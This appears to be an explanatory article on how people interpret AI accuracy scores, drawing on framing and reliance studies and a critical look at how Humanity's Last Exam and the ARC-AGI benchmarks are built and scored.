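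Someone who reads a published AI score may well have to guess how experts would have scored. Because of anchoring, that guess will probably stay too close to whatever number is at hand, such as the model's own score or a figure from a different test.

The wording of a relevant comparison can also make the same result look better or worse. In *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing*, people rated someone's health higher when told how far the person's vitamin intake was above a low standard than when told how far the same intake was below a high one. The invented model that scored 60% in biology was 26 points above the novices and 10 points below the experts. A developer who reports only the first comparison can expect a more favorable response.

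### From 98% to 99%

Suppose a new model gets 99% of the questions on a test right and the old one got 98%. The developer can say that accuracy rose by one percentage point or that the number of errors fell by half. The second figure comes from dividing the gain by the errors that the old model still made:

reduction in errors = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score) = (99 − 98) / (100 − 98) = 50%

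Either description is correct, and the better one depends on what the reader has to decide.

| Decision | Useful figure | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to switch models for occasional questions | Right answers per 100 | 98 | 99 |
| How many staff to keep for correcting 10,000 invoices a month | Mistakes per month | 200 | 100 |
| Whether to let the model work alone on a 50-step job that any mistake would ruin | Chance of no mistake | 36% | 61% |

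The last row assumes that each step is as hard as a test question and that mistakes are independent, so the chance of finishing is 0.98 or 0.99 to the 50th power. The extra point is very valuable to that buyer, but someone who asks a few questions a week and checks the answers will barely notice it.

A relative figure can mislead if the reader doesn't know the starting rate. Errors also halve when they fall from 0.02% to 0.01%, but that prevents only one mistake in 10,000 answers. When researchers asked 150 gynaecologists what a "25% mortality reduction from breast cancer" through screening meant, 31% answered that 25 or 250 fewer women in every 1,000 would die. The actual reduction was about one in 1,000. A gain in points can mislead too if the reader doesn't know the starting score. A rise from 50% to 51% is also one point, but it removes only a fiftieth of the errors.

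The claim that errors have halved is also uncertain. On a test of 400 questions, the old model made eight mistakes and the new one made four. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a sampling error of about ±1.7 points on the difference, so luck could easily explain the one-point gain. And if the answer key is wrong on four questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 99%, so the new model may have made no real mistakes and the old one only four. To judge such a claim, readers need the number of questions and an estimate of the errors in the key as well as the two scores.

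### Half full, half empty

So far this account has treated a response to wording mostly as an error, on the grounds that "75% lean" and "25% fat" describe the same beef. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, dispute that. A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers have reasons for the words they choose. They argue that a response to framing is irrational only if the descriptions are also *information equivalent*, meaning that the listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

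In a classic 2003 experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to call a cup with liquid at the halfway mark "half empty" if it had started out full. Listeners who heard "half empty" were also more likely to infer that it had started out full. Similarly, someone who calls beef "75% lean" may be hinting that it is leaner than usual, and a shopper who doesn't know how lean beef usually is would be sensible to infer that it is.

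Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences could produce a framing effect without any difference in wording. In the study, 414 students imagined recruiting basketball players for a college team. Some rated a player's value to the team, giving him 4.93 out of 10 if they read that he "made 40% of his shots" and 3.42 if they read that he "missed 60%". Others read one of the same descriptions and estimated what share of his shots a typical player makes. Those who read "made" guessed 42%, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%.

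The researchers then gave each of these guesses to a new student, as if it were background information, along with the same description of the player, which listed both the shots made and the shots missed. Ratings were still higher when the guess came from someone who had read "made" (5.50) than when it came from someone who had read "missed" (4.46), so a belief about what is typical was enough to change the judgement. This effect was about half the size of the ordinary framing effect (0.40 against 0.81), though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

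If people use wording to work out what is typical, those who already know what is typical should be affected less. Leong and colleagues told 364 people online about a basketball player who either "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws, which is very poor for a professional. The wording changed the rating by an estimated 2.27 points among people who got none of six basketball questions right, but by only 0.56 among those who got all six right. Basketball knowledge made almost no difference to the framing effect in a second question, about a medical treatment. The evidence that knowledge reduces the effect is only moderately strong, and an unplanned analysis found the pattern in women but not in men, who showed no framing effect in the basketball question.

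Inference is probably only part of the explanation. Words like "lean" have pleasant associations, and Holford and colleagues found that these associations and guesses about the speaker's attitude each explained part of the effect in their experiments. Another explanation, query theory, is that a frame changes the order in which people think of reasons for and against an option. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that changing this order reduced the effect of framing on choices from 0.92 to 0.39.

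None of these experiments involved AI scores, but the reply from information leakage applies fairly naturally to such scores. Leong and colleagues mention that speakers are more likely to describe a research team by its failure rate when the team is obviously inept. A safety researcher who writes that a model "still fails 20% of the time" is likewise signalling that she considers this too many, and a reader without a baseline has reason to take her view into account. The choice of wording is much less informative when it comes from a company that would have chosen the flattering version whatever the result. Readers who draw the usual inference from the company's "80% correct" will imagine a lower typical score than the evidence supports.

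Printing both figures, "80% correct and 20% incorrect", removes the selective wording but may not be neutral. In Leong and colleagues' study, students gave higher ratings overall when they saw both shots made and shots missed, and earlier research also found that giving both descriptions leads to relatively favorable judgements. The students' ratings also depended heavily on the typical figure they were given, with a correlation of about 0.77 in absolute value, even though that figure was only another student's guess.

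## "This AI is 90% accurate": what people do with a stated accuracy

The shoppers in the ground beef experiment only had to say what they thought of the meat. Someone who uses an AI system also has to decide whether to act on its advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan. Researchers call the accuracy figure that users see before or during use the *stated accuracy*. They measure *reliance*, or how often people follow the system's advice.

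Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, including how one had rated the other for qualities such as sincerity and fun. They predicted whether the rater would want to see the other person again, then saw a machine learning model's prediction and could change their answer.

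Everyone saw the same dates and predictions. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. The other groups read that it had been correct on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models, one with each accuracy, that made identical predictions for these 40 dates.

The researchers measured reliance in two ways. The *agreement fraction* is the share of a person's final answers that match the model's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer. Switching is the better sign of influence, because a person can agree with a model by coincidence.

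Over the first 20 dates, people who had read "90%" or "95%" followed the model more often than people who had read "60%", "70%" or nothing. Differences between the 90% and 95% groups, and among the other three, were mostly too small to detect. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) gives approximate figures for the experiment. People with no stated accuracy agreed with the model about 75% of the time and switched in about 30% of disagreements, and stating 60% or 70% didn't change either figure. At 90% and 95%, agreement rose only to about 80%.

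Surprisingly, "60%" didn't make people more cautious than no figure at all, even though it is only ten points above chance on a yes-or-no question. Perhaps the people who saw no figure had imagined a mediocre model, or those who read "60%" couldn't tell how poor it was. No participant saw more than one accuracy figure, just as some of Hsee's students saw only one dictionary, and the experiment can't separate these explanations or show where between 70% and 90% people start to respond.

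Low pay doesn't seem to explain the weak response. Some participants got a flat $1.50, while others could earn an extra 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $4 more. The bonus made no detectable difference to how often people followed the model.

### After twenty predictions

Halfway through, participants saw how many of their own answers and how many of the model's had been correct. The model had always scored 80%. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before they saw this, but only 1.4% afterwards. He and colleagues describe the effect as "canceled out", which is too strong, because it was still detectable. In half of the comparisons between people who had read "60%" and people who had read "90%" or "95%", the "60%" group switched clearly less.

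People could reasonably keep giving the stated figure some weight, since 20 predictions are weak evidence. A model that is 90% accurate in the long run would get 16 or fewer out of 20 correct about 13% of the time, and a model that is 70% accurate would get 16 or more correct about 24% of the time. Someone who had just seen 16 correct predictions could still sensibly prefer the model with the higher stated accuracy.

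A much worse result should count for more. Yin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 757 people, in which the model had a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% and then scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates. The stated accuracy still affected how often people followed the model after they saw it score 100%, but the researchers detected no effect after people saw it score 55%. A model that is truly 90% accurate would get only 11 out of 20 right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so people who saw that score had good reason to stop believing the 90% claim.

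They may still have given the stated accuracy some weight, though. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracies were 50% and 90%. This wider gap still affected how much people relied on the model after they had seen it score 55%. The accuracy people observed also had a clear effect. Everyone received identical predictions in the second half, but those who had seen the model do well in the first half followed it more.

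An unplanned analysis suggests that people mainly compared the model's performance with their own rather than with the stated accuracy. In the main experiment, reliance rose after the feedback screen in every group, even among people who had read "95%" and then saw only 80%. If those people had mainly compared the model's result with the claim, they should have relied on it less. But only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, so nearly everyone saw on the screen that it had done better than they had.

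The researchers then looked at people who scored above the model's stated accuracy of 60% but below its observed accuracy of 80%. These people also relied on the model more afterwards. Their switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points among the 75 with flat pay and by 11 among the 71 who could earn a bonus. Yin and colleagues conclude that people seem to compare the model's observed accuracy with their own.

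That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Every participant saw a feedback screen, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could explain part of the rise. These factors can't easily explain all of it, because there was no clear change among people who had read that the model was 90% accurate, seen it score 55% and scored lower than that themselves. These people had learned that the model was better than they were but also far worse than its stated accuracy.

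Other research has found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. The speed-dating participants never learned which of the model's predictions were wrong. They saw two totals instead, which are much easier to use than a memory of individual errors. Most users of an AI system get less information than that.

### Trains, weather forecasts and vaccines

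Perhaps people follow an accurate system less than they should because they don't understand what the percentage means. He et al. tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. As with the speed dates, participants made a decision, saw the system's recommendation and then decided again. They earned an extra 10 pence for each correct decision.

One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read this and an analogy comparing the system's reliability with the punctuality of French trains, the five-day weather forecast or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid. The system was right on seven of the ten applications.

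| What participants saw | People | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
| Recommendation and "75% accurate" | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, "75% accurate" and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

Neither the percentage nor the analogy had a detectable effect on any measure of reliance. The analogy group made fewer correct decisions than the others. The one-point gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

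There is little evidence that the analogies helped people understand the accuracy. The analogy group didn't report understanding the system better than the others did. Within that group, people familiar with the thing in the analogy reported better understanding than people who weren't, but nobody tested their understanding. Only about a third of the group commented favorably on the analogies. Some participants said the percentage was clear enough by itself, and others knew nothing about French trains. One found the comparison with weather forecasts amusing because they thought forecasts were usually wrong.

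In a follow-up, 248 people saw all three analogies and made four loan decisions with each. They knew much more about weather forecasts and the vaccine than about French trains, but relied on the system equally whichever analogy they saw. This makes it less likely that unfamiliar examples caused the original result. The follow-up doesn't show whether an analogy is better than none, because everyone in it saw analogies.

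The researchers' preferred explanation is that people overrated their own skill. Someone who thinks she can judge loans correctly 85% of the time compares the system with that score, so she has no reason to follow it if it is right 75% of the time, however well she understands the figure. In a pilot, 20 people who judged the applications without help got only 43% right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. In the main study, participants would have got 70% right by accepting every recommendation.

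This explanation fits the speed-dating results, where people relied on the model more after learning their own scores. But He and colleagues never asked participants how good they thought they were at judging loans. The participants' mistakes were almost evenly split between rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice, and overconfidence would explain only the rejections.

General attitudes to automation predicted behavior better than the stated accuracy did. People who tended to trust automated systems agreed with this one more often, with a modest correlation of 0.28. Participants' self-rated skill with numbers had no detectable effect.

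The analogies also supplied the wrong kind of comparison. Learning that French trains are on time about as often as the system is right may make 75% more vivid, but it doesn't show whether 75% is good for judging loans. To decide that, participants needed to know how often they, or a professional lender, would be right. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make some predictions before using a model, so they can learn how good they are at the task.

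People who can't tell a 75% accurate system's good advice from its bad should follow all of it, not 75% of it. On yes-or-no decisions, following all of it makes them right 75% of the time. If they follow it at random three times out of four and do the opposite the rest of the time, they will be right on only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of decisions. Rejecting advice helps only if they can recognise some of the mistakes.

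### How much weight a stated 90% gets

People may also give high percentages too little weight. When people choose between gambles, they tend to act as if large probabilities were smaller than stated and small ones were larger. Psychologists describe this with a *weighting function*, which converts a stated probability into the weight it seems to have in a decision. Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026), who studied the wordings "correct 80%" and "incorrect 20%" with groups of 91 and 20 people, fitted a function with the parameters γ = 0.694 and δ = 0.936. In a standard form of the function, the weight of a probability p is:

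w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With γ below 1, the weights change slowly in the middle of the scale and quickly near the ends. With δ below 1, all the weights are slightly lower than they would otherwise be. For a stated 90%, 0.9^0.694 is about 0.929 and 0.1^0.694 is about 0.202, so:

w(0.9) = (0.936 × 0.929) / (0.936 × 0.929 + 0.202) ≈ 0.81

| Stated probability | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
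| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |

A person with these weights would treat a 90% accurate system much as someone who took probabilities at face value would treat an 81% accurate one. That could partly explain why agreement rose so little at high stated accuracies. It can't be the only reason, because people relied on the speed-dating model more after the feedback screen even though its stated accuracy hadn't changed.

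The function doesn't explain why positive wording usually makes things look better. It gives "correct 80%" a weight of 71% and "incorrect 20%" a weight of 26%. The second leaves 74% for being correct, so the negative wording should make the system look slightly better. If people prefer a system described as "correct 80%", the cause must be something else, such as pleasant associations or what they infer from the speaker's choice of words.

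The function also gives a percentage point more weight near the top of the scale than in the middle. Going from 98% to 99% adds about 2.5 points of weight, while going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.7. This may help developers who advertise small gains on nearly perfect scores, but money gambles are weak evidence of how people read accuracy scores. Weights also differ from beliefs, since someone can know that 90% means nine times out of ten and still be reluctant to bet on it.

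### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

Most users never see a system's score. They form an impression of its accuracy from the answers they get, and that impression depends on whether they notice the mistakes. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) studied this in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, using sentences in which shoppers described a jacket or a laptop they wanted. A classifier, a system that sorts items into categories, had supposedly labelled each sentence as being about a jacket or a laptop.

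Some sentences were easy to classify, such as one that asked for "lots of pockets and a hood." Others were harder, and some were impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one." The researchers had first asked 54 people to classify sentences, and called a sentence impossible if only about half chose the right product.

They then invented three classifiers and showed each to a separate group of 45 people. Each classifier labelled the same 30 sentences and got 22 right (73%), but each made its eight mistakes on a different kind of sentence. Afterwards, participants estimated how many sentences their classifier had got right.

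| Where the classifier made its mistakes | True accuracy | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |

The participants often accepted the classifier's labels when they couldn't tell which product a sentence described. When it mislabelled eight of the ten impossible sentences, they accepted 67% of its labels for those sentences, compared with 21% for the easy sentences when it mislabelled eight of those ten. Several explained that they had said yes whenever a sentence could have described either product.

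Doubt could also lower a classifier's perceived accuracy. In another comparison, two classifiers made no mistakes, but the one given a mix of easy, difficult and impossible sentences seemed less accurate than the one given only easy sentences. Participants had apparently rejected some correct labels because they couldn't tell the labels were correct.

These people didn't know that a machine had supposedly chosen the labels, and they saw no stated accuracy that might have corrected their impression. With those reservations, the experiment suggests that people's experience with a system is a biased check on its published score. A system that is wrong mainly where its users can't judge the answer will seem better than it is. An expert using the same system may notice more of its mistakes and think the published score is too high, even though the score and the expert's impression describe the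 same performance.

### Which mistakes people will put up with

Even users who know exactly how often a system is wrong may disagree about whether it is good enough. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) was prompted by a system that identified household appliances from their electricity use with 85% to 90% accuracy. Raising the average to 94% took later researchers several years and new hardware, but nobody had a systematic way to find out whether users had needed the improvement.

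Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this, especially for rare events. If a burglar breaks into a house on one day in the year, an alarm that never sounds is right on 364 days out of 365, or 99.7% of the time, but it is useless. Kay and colleagues therefore described systems by two other measures:

recall = real events detected / all real events

precision = real events detected / all alerts

Suppose ten strangers enter a house, and the alarm goes off for eight of them and twice for family members. The alarm's recall is 80%, because it missed two of the ten strangers. Its precision is also 80%, because two of its ten alerts were false.

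The team asked 50 people about four imaginary applications. One tracked the electricity use of appliances, and one located colleagues at work. The other two were the same burglar alarm, except that one texted the owner and the other called the police. For each application, participants judged 16 combinations of precision and recall, from 50% to 100% on each, and said whether they would find the accuracy acceptable. The survey used counts such as "8 of the 10 times", because people tend to reason better with counts than with percentages.

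The researchers then estimated how much weight people put on precision, from 0 (only recall matters) to 1 (only precision matters). In the half of the survey that compared the two alarms, the weight was 0.42 for the text message and 0.53 for the call to the police. People would accept more false texts than false calls to the police in return for catching more intruders.

Two invented alarms illustrate this difference. Alarm A detects all ten intruders but also raises ten false alerts. Alarm B detects only five of the ten but raises no false alerts. The usual summary measure, the F1 score, weights precision and recall equally, so both alarms get the same score. The last two columns of the next table combine precision and recall using the weights from the survey, with the formula precision^weight × recall^(1 − weight).

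| Alarm | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Score if it sends a text | Score if it calls the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| B | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Alarm A is better for sending texts and alarm B is slightly better for calling the police, though only the consequence of an alert differs between the two uses. With each extra hundredth on this scale, the odds that someone would find the accuracy acceptable typically rose by about 20%, so an increase of ten hundredths would raise an even chance to roughly 86%.

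These weights are rough, and the difference between the two alarms is better supported than either number. A separate group of participants who judged the text-message alarm gave precision a weight of only 0.30, well below the 0.42 above, and the combined estimate was 0.36. The police alarm's 0.53 is too close to 0.5 to show that people valued precision above recall for that alarm.

Some mistakes can be more harmful than others in real software too. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues with an assistant that found meeting requests in emails. Users thought it was less accurate when it was tuned to avoid false detections than when it was tuned to avoid missing meetings. Users can probably delete a false detection in a moment, whereas a missed meeting can cause much more trouble.

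People's answers about imaginary systems may also exaggerate how much accuracy matters to them. Kay and colleagues asked 22 people to rate the rain forecasts they actually used, and compared the ratings with the forecasters' records in Seattle. These ratings varied less with accuracy than the same people's answers to hypothetical questions about the forecasts did, and people rated a given level of accuracy as more acceptable. That may be partly because people stop using forecasts they can't tolerate.

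Predictions based on the survey missed a person's rating of a real forecast by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Simply predicting the middle rating for everyone would have missed by 1.09 points, so using the survey reduced the error by only 0.16 points.

### From a classifier to a language model

None of these studies tested how the public, officials, journalists or practitioners read a language model's benchmark score. The participants were mostly online workers and volunteers, and they judged systems that did one simple job. Yin and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where a task needs expertise or the stakes are very high, as in medicine. Their participants also used the model for only 40 predictions, too few to show how trust develops over months.

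The speed-dating model's stated accuracy also came from the same kind of prediction that participants then had to make. A language model's 90% usually comes from a benchmark of, for example, mathematics problems, while people who read that figure may want help with a tenancy agreement. Many of them will never use the model enough to check the claim, so they are most like the speed-dating participants before the feedback screen. The stated accuracy had the most influence at that stage, but even then it raised agreement by only about five points.

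People can also carry an impression of a general-purpose model from one task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a student who uses an AI to correct an essay's grammar and then trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city. The student can probably tell whether the grammar is right, but may not discover that the travel advice was wrong until they get there. According to the paper, how people revise their beliefs about accuracy between such different tasks is relatively underexplored.

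## Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI: what a benchmark percentage is measured against

Few readers of a language model's benchmark score can try the task themselves to find out how hard it is, as people who judged speed dates or loan applications could. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another quotes a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks for all the closed syllables, according to recent research on a medieval pronunciation tradition. Someone who reads that a model scored 61.4% on such questions has almost no experience to compare the score with.

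The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released HLE in early 2025, when the best models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presents HLE as a much harder successor to MMLU. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions. The public exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects.

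### Questions chosen because models failed them

Before contributors submitted a question, the organisers' software tested it on several leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more for questions without images. A question that needed an exact short answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this test and went to human reviewers, who chose the final set.

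This filter made low early scores almost certain. If a teacher tried out exam questions on one student and kept only those the student got wrong, that student would score close to zero on the finished exam, however much she knew. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design". The four main models in the filter scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam.

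The models used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam scored above zero on it because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, it will usually get it wrong during screening, so the question is kept. The model then has a one in ten chance of answering it correctly in the exam. This is why Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

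Some early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were below chance. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each, so blind guessing would earn up to about 5% overall (24% of the questions × a one in five chance). GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%. They scored below chance because the filter had kept the multiple-choice questions that these models answered incorrectly.

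HLE is roughly a collection of things that the models of late 2024 got wrong. Contributors also tried questions that the models answered correctly, but those questions don't count towards the score. A news article from Texas A&M University (2026), one of whose professors contributed to the exam, claims that HLE highlights "how much knowledge remains uniquely human", but a low score can't show that because the questions aren't a sample of human knowledge. To estimate how much expert knowledge the models lacked, one would need to know how they did on every question the experts first thought of. The 13,000 questions that got through from 70,000 attempts don't provide that figure, since contributors could rework a question and try it again.

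### From 13.4% to 61.4%

About 14% of the questions include an image, which some models can't process, so the most consistent comparison over time uses only the text questions. Phan and colleagues report the first four scores below. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got the fifth in September 2026. All five models worked without tools such as web search.

| Model | Text-only score | Helped to filter the questions |
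|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | Yes |
| o1 | 7.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | No |

o3-mini's 13.4% is a better starting point than o1's 7.8%, because the organisers didn't use o3-mini to filter out questions. It may still be a little low, since o3-mini probably shared many weaknesses with OpenAI's other models. Between these two dates, GPT-5 scored 25.3% on the full exam, including the image questions. That score is roughly comparable with the others, because leaving out the image questions had changed the early scores by less than half a point.

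*ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in language models, counts 2,158 questions in the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. With that many questions, the sampling error for a score of 61.4% is about ±2 points, so luck can't explain a gain of 48 points. But the questions have been public since early 2025, and a model's training data may have included some of them with their answers. The *Nature* version lists models released after the exam separately because their developers had access to it. The organisers also keep a private set of similar questions. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, some of its gain would have come from memorising answers.

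Scores with tools belong in a separate series from scores without them, because a model with web search can look up facts it doesn't know and might even find a page that gives the exam's answers. In *Rufus-Air*, an Amazon report on training an open model of that name, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave their models web search, a page reader and a tool for running Python code, and blocked websites that could leak answers. Rufus-Air scored 51.1%, which seems to put this fairly small model only ten points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

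That comparison is worthless, both because of the tools and because Rufus-Air answered different questions. Its questions came from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a checked and revised edition of the exam.

Some reports make it hard to tell whether a model had tools. Chang and colleagues found that the model card for Sarvam, an Indian model, gives its score on a mathematics contest as "88.3 (96.7)", in a row labelled as a result with tools. The card doesn't specify which number is the score without tools, so they assumed it was 88.3.

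### Wrong answers and the ceiling

The filter could also concentrate mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question goes forward. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 questions, 50 have a wrong key. The models correctly answer 800 of the 950 sound questions, so those 800 drop out. The models are marked wrong on all 50 faulty questions, so those stay in. That leaves 150 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 25% before any person reviews them.

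Human review should remove many of these mistakes. The reviewers all had graduate degrees, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so the organisers invited the public to report errors after the release. According to Scale Labs, the public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500 after the organisers acted on this feedback and removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web.

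The organisers also had students from leading American universities audit the exam by solving a sample of 200 questions in full. They let the question writers reply to objections, then used the results to find and fix similar problems elsewhere. After auditing another 200 questions, they estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public set. An outside audit in 2025, by Skarlinski, Laurent, Bou and White of the research laboratory FutureHouse, reported a higher rate for part of the exam under the title *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*.

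| Audit | Subjects | Answers in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers, final audit | All | 15.4% |
| Organisers, after discussion among reviewers | Biology, chemistry and health | about 18% |
| Organisers, counting any single objection | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | about 30% |

The organisers argue that FutureHouse's method resembled counting every objection, and that discussion resolves many of them. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. The organisers add that some questions draw on contributors' own unpublished experiments, which an outsider can't look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

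The point about single objections is good, and the jump from 18% to 25% supports it. The defence of unpublished results is weaker. Phan and colleagues promise that each answer is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that only its author can confirm isn't easily verifiable, even if it is correct. The FutureHouse figure also doesn't apply to the whole exam. Biology, medicine and chemistry supply only about 18% of the questions, while mathematics supplies 41%.

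If every disputed answer were wrong, the ceiling for the whole exam would be about 85%. A sample of 200 questions leaves an error of about ±5 points, so anything from 80% to 90% is plausible. With guessing worth 5%, Claude Opus 5.5's score then becomes:

corrected score = (61.4 − 5) / (85 − 5) ≈ 71%

This is only a rough position on the scale. Some disputed answers are probably right, which would raise the ceiling, and a model can match a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the question's author or has memorised the answer key. Still, the model probably has about 24 points left to gain, rather than 39. If a future model scored 95%, the first thing to check would be whether it had seen the answers.

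### Would a high score show expert-level performance?

Phan and colleagues claim that high accuracy on HLE would demonstrate knowledge at the frontier of science and expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers. They add that a high score wouldn't by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own or has reached "artificial general intelligence".

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote the claim as an example of how benchmarks feed a myth about AI becoming human-like. They omit its caveat about research and general intelligence, making it look bolder than it was. Their main objection concerns *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what people think it measures. They argue that test designers should define the quality precisely for a given purpose, build the test to fit that definition, and then gather evidence that it does.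 They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition or none. Almost half offered no justification or evidence that they measured the right thing.

Branford and Kraft also urge scepticism because the companies that make such claims profit from them. That is a reason to check the claims, but it doesn't show that they are false, and a poor average across 445 benchmarks doesn't show that HLE is a bad one. Their demand for a definition is much harder to answer, because nobody has worked out what score on HLE counts as expert-level, and the answer depends heavily on which experts one means.

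The question writers would collectively score 100%, because each knows the answer to their own question. A single expert who took the whole exam would do far worse. A mathematician who could solve a fifth of the mathematics questions and nothing else would score about 8%, the same as o1. By her standard, models had reached expert level before HLE came out. The most useful comparison, between these extremes, would be the score of specialists who each answer other people's questions in their own field. That score could be 30% or 80%.

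No one appears to have measured a human score for the whole exam. Phan and colleagues write of a significant gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but they measured models against an answer key. *ReThinker* gives an average of over 90% for human experts but names no study that produced the figure. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the audits. If experts dispute about 15% of the answers, independent experts would struggle to match the key more than 90% of the time.

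A narrower version of the claim still holds. A model that gets 61.4% of these questions right without tools can answer specialist questions across more fields than any one person could, and Branford and Kraft's general doubts about benchmarks don't change that. But the score doesn't show that the model equals a chemist in chemistry or a classicist in classics, because it averages over large differences between subjects. In early 2025, o3-mini got 18.6% in mathematics but only 5.2% in the humanities. If all eight subject groups had counted equally, its overall score would have been 10.0% instead of 13.4%.

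Most people also expect an expert to recognise when a question is beyond them. The organisers asked each model how confident it was in each answer and compared that with how often it was right. The models in the original paper had calibration errors of 73% to 89%, where zero is perfect, because they gave wrong answers with great confidence. GPT-5 later had an error of 50%. The accuracy score doesn't include calibration, so two models could both score 61.4% even if only one could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

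### ARC-AGI-2: an average person and a whole panel

The ARC-AGI tests do come with human results. They are made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

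The foundation tested the tasks on members of the public and reported that the average tester solved 60% of them and that each task was solved by at least two people. The second result doesn't require any individual to have scored near 100%, though people can easily shorten it to "humans score 100%". If ten people try each task, and each has a 60% chance of solving it, 99.8% of the tasks will have at least two solvers.

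A model that scores 80% is 20 points above the average tester's 60% and 20 points below the panel's 100%. The average tester is the right comparison for judging whether the model outperforms an ordinary person. The panel's score combines the results of many people, counting only the tasks each one solved.

The ARC-AGI panel result is more useful as evidence of the highest achievable score. When two people independently reach the answer in the key, the task is very probably sound, so a perfect model should score close to 100%. HLE lacks equivalent evidence because its reviewers mostly didn't solve the questions.

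The foundation also used the panel to select tasks, keeping only those that at least two people had solved. That makes sense for a test of things people can do, but it excludes any puzzle that an AI could solve and people couldn't. Like HLE's removal of questions that models could answer, this filter makes models look weaker relative to people than they would on an unfiltered set.

### ARC-AGI-3: solving a level and scoring 100%

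ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal. The foundation reports that humans solve 100% of these games, but a model's percentage also depends on how many actions it needs, so it is not the share of games the model solves.

Under the scoring method published at the launch, a level that the model doesn't finish earns nothing. For a level that it does finish, the formula is:

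level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the model)²

The human baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among people playing the game for the first time. Later levels count for more than early ones, and the final score is an average across the games. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, the formula gives these results:

| Actions taken | Level score |
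|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 200 | 1% |

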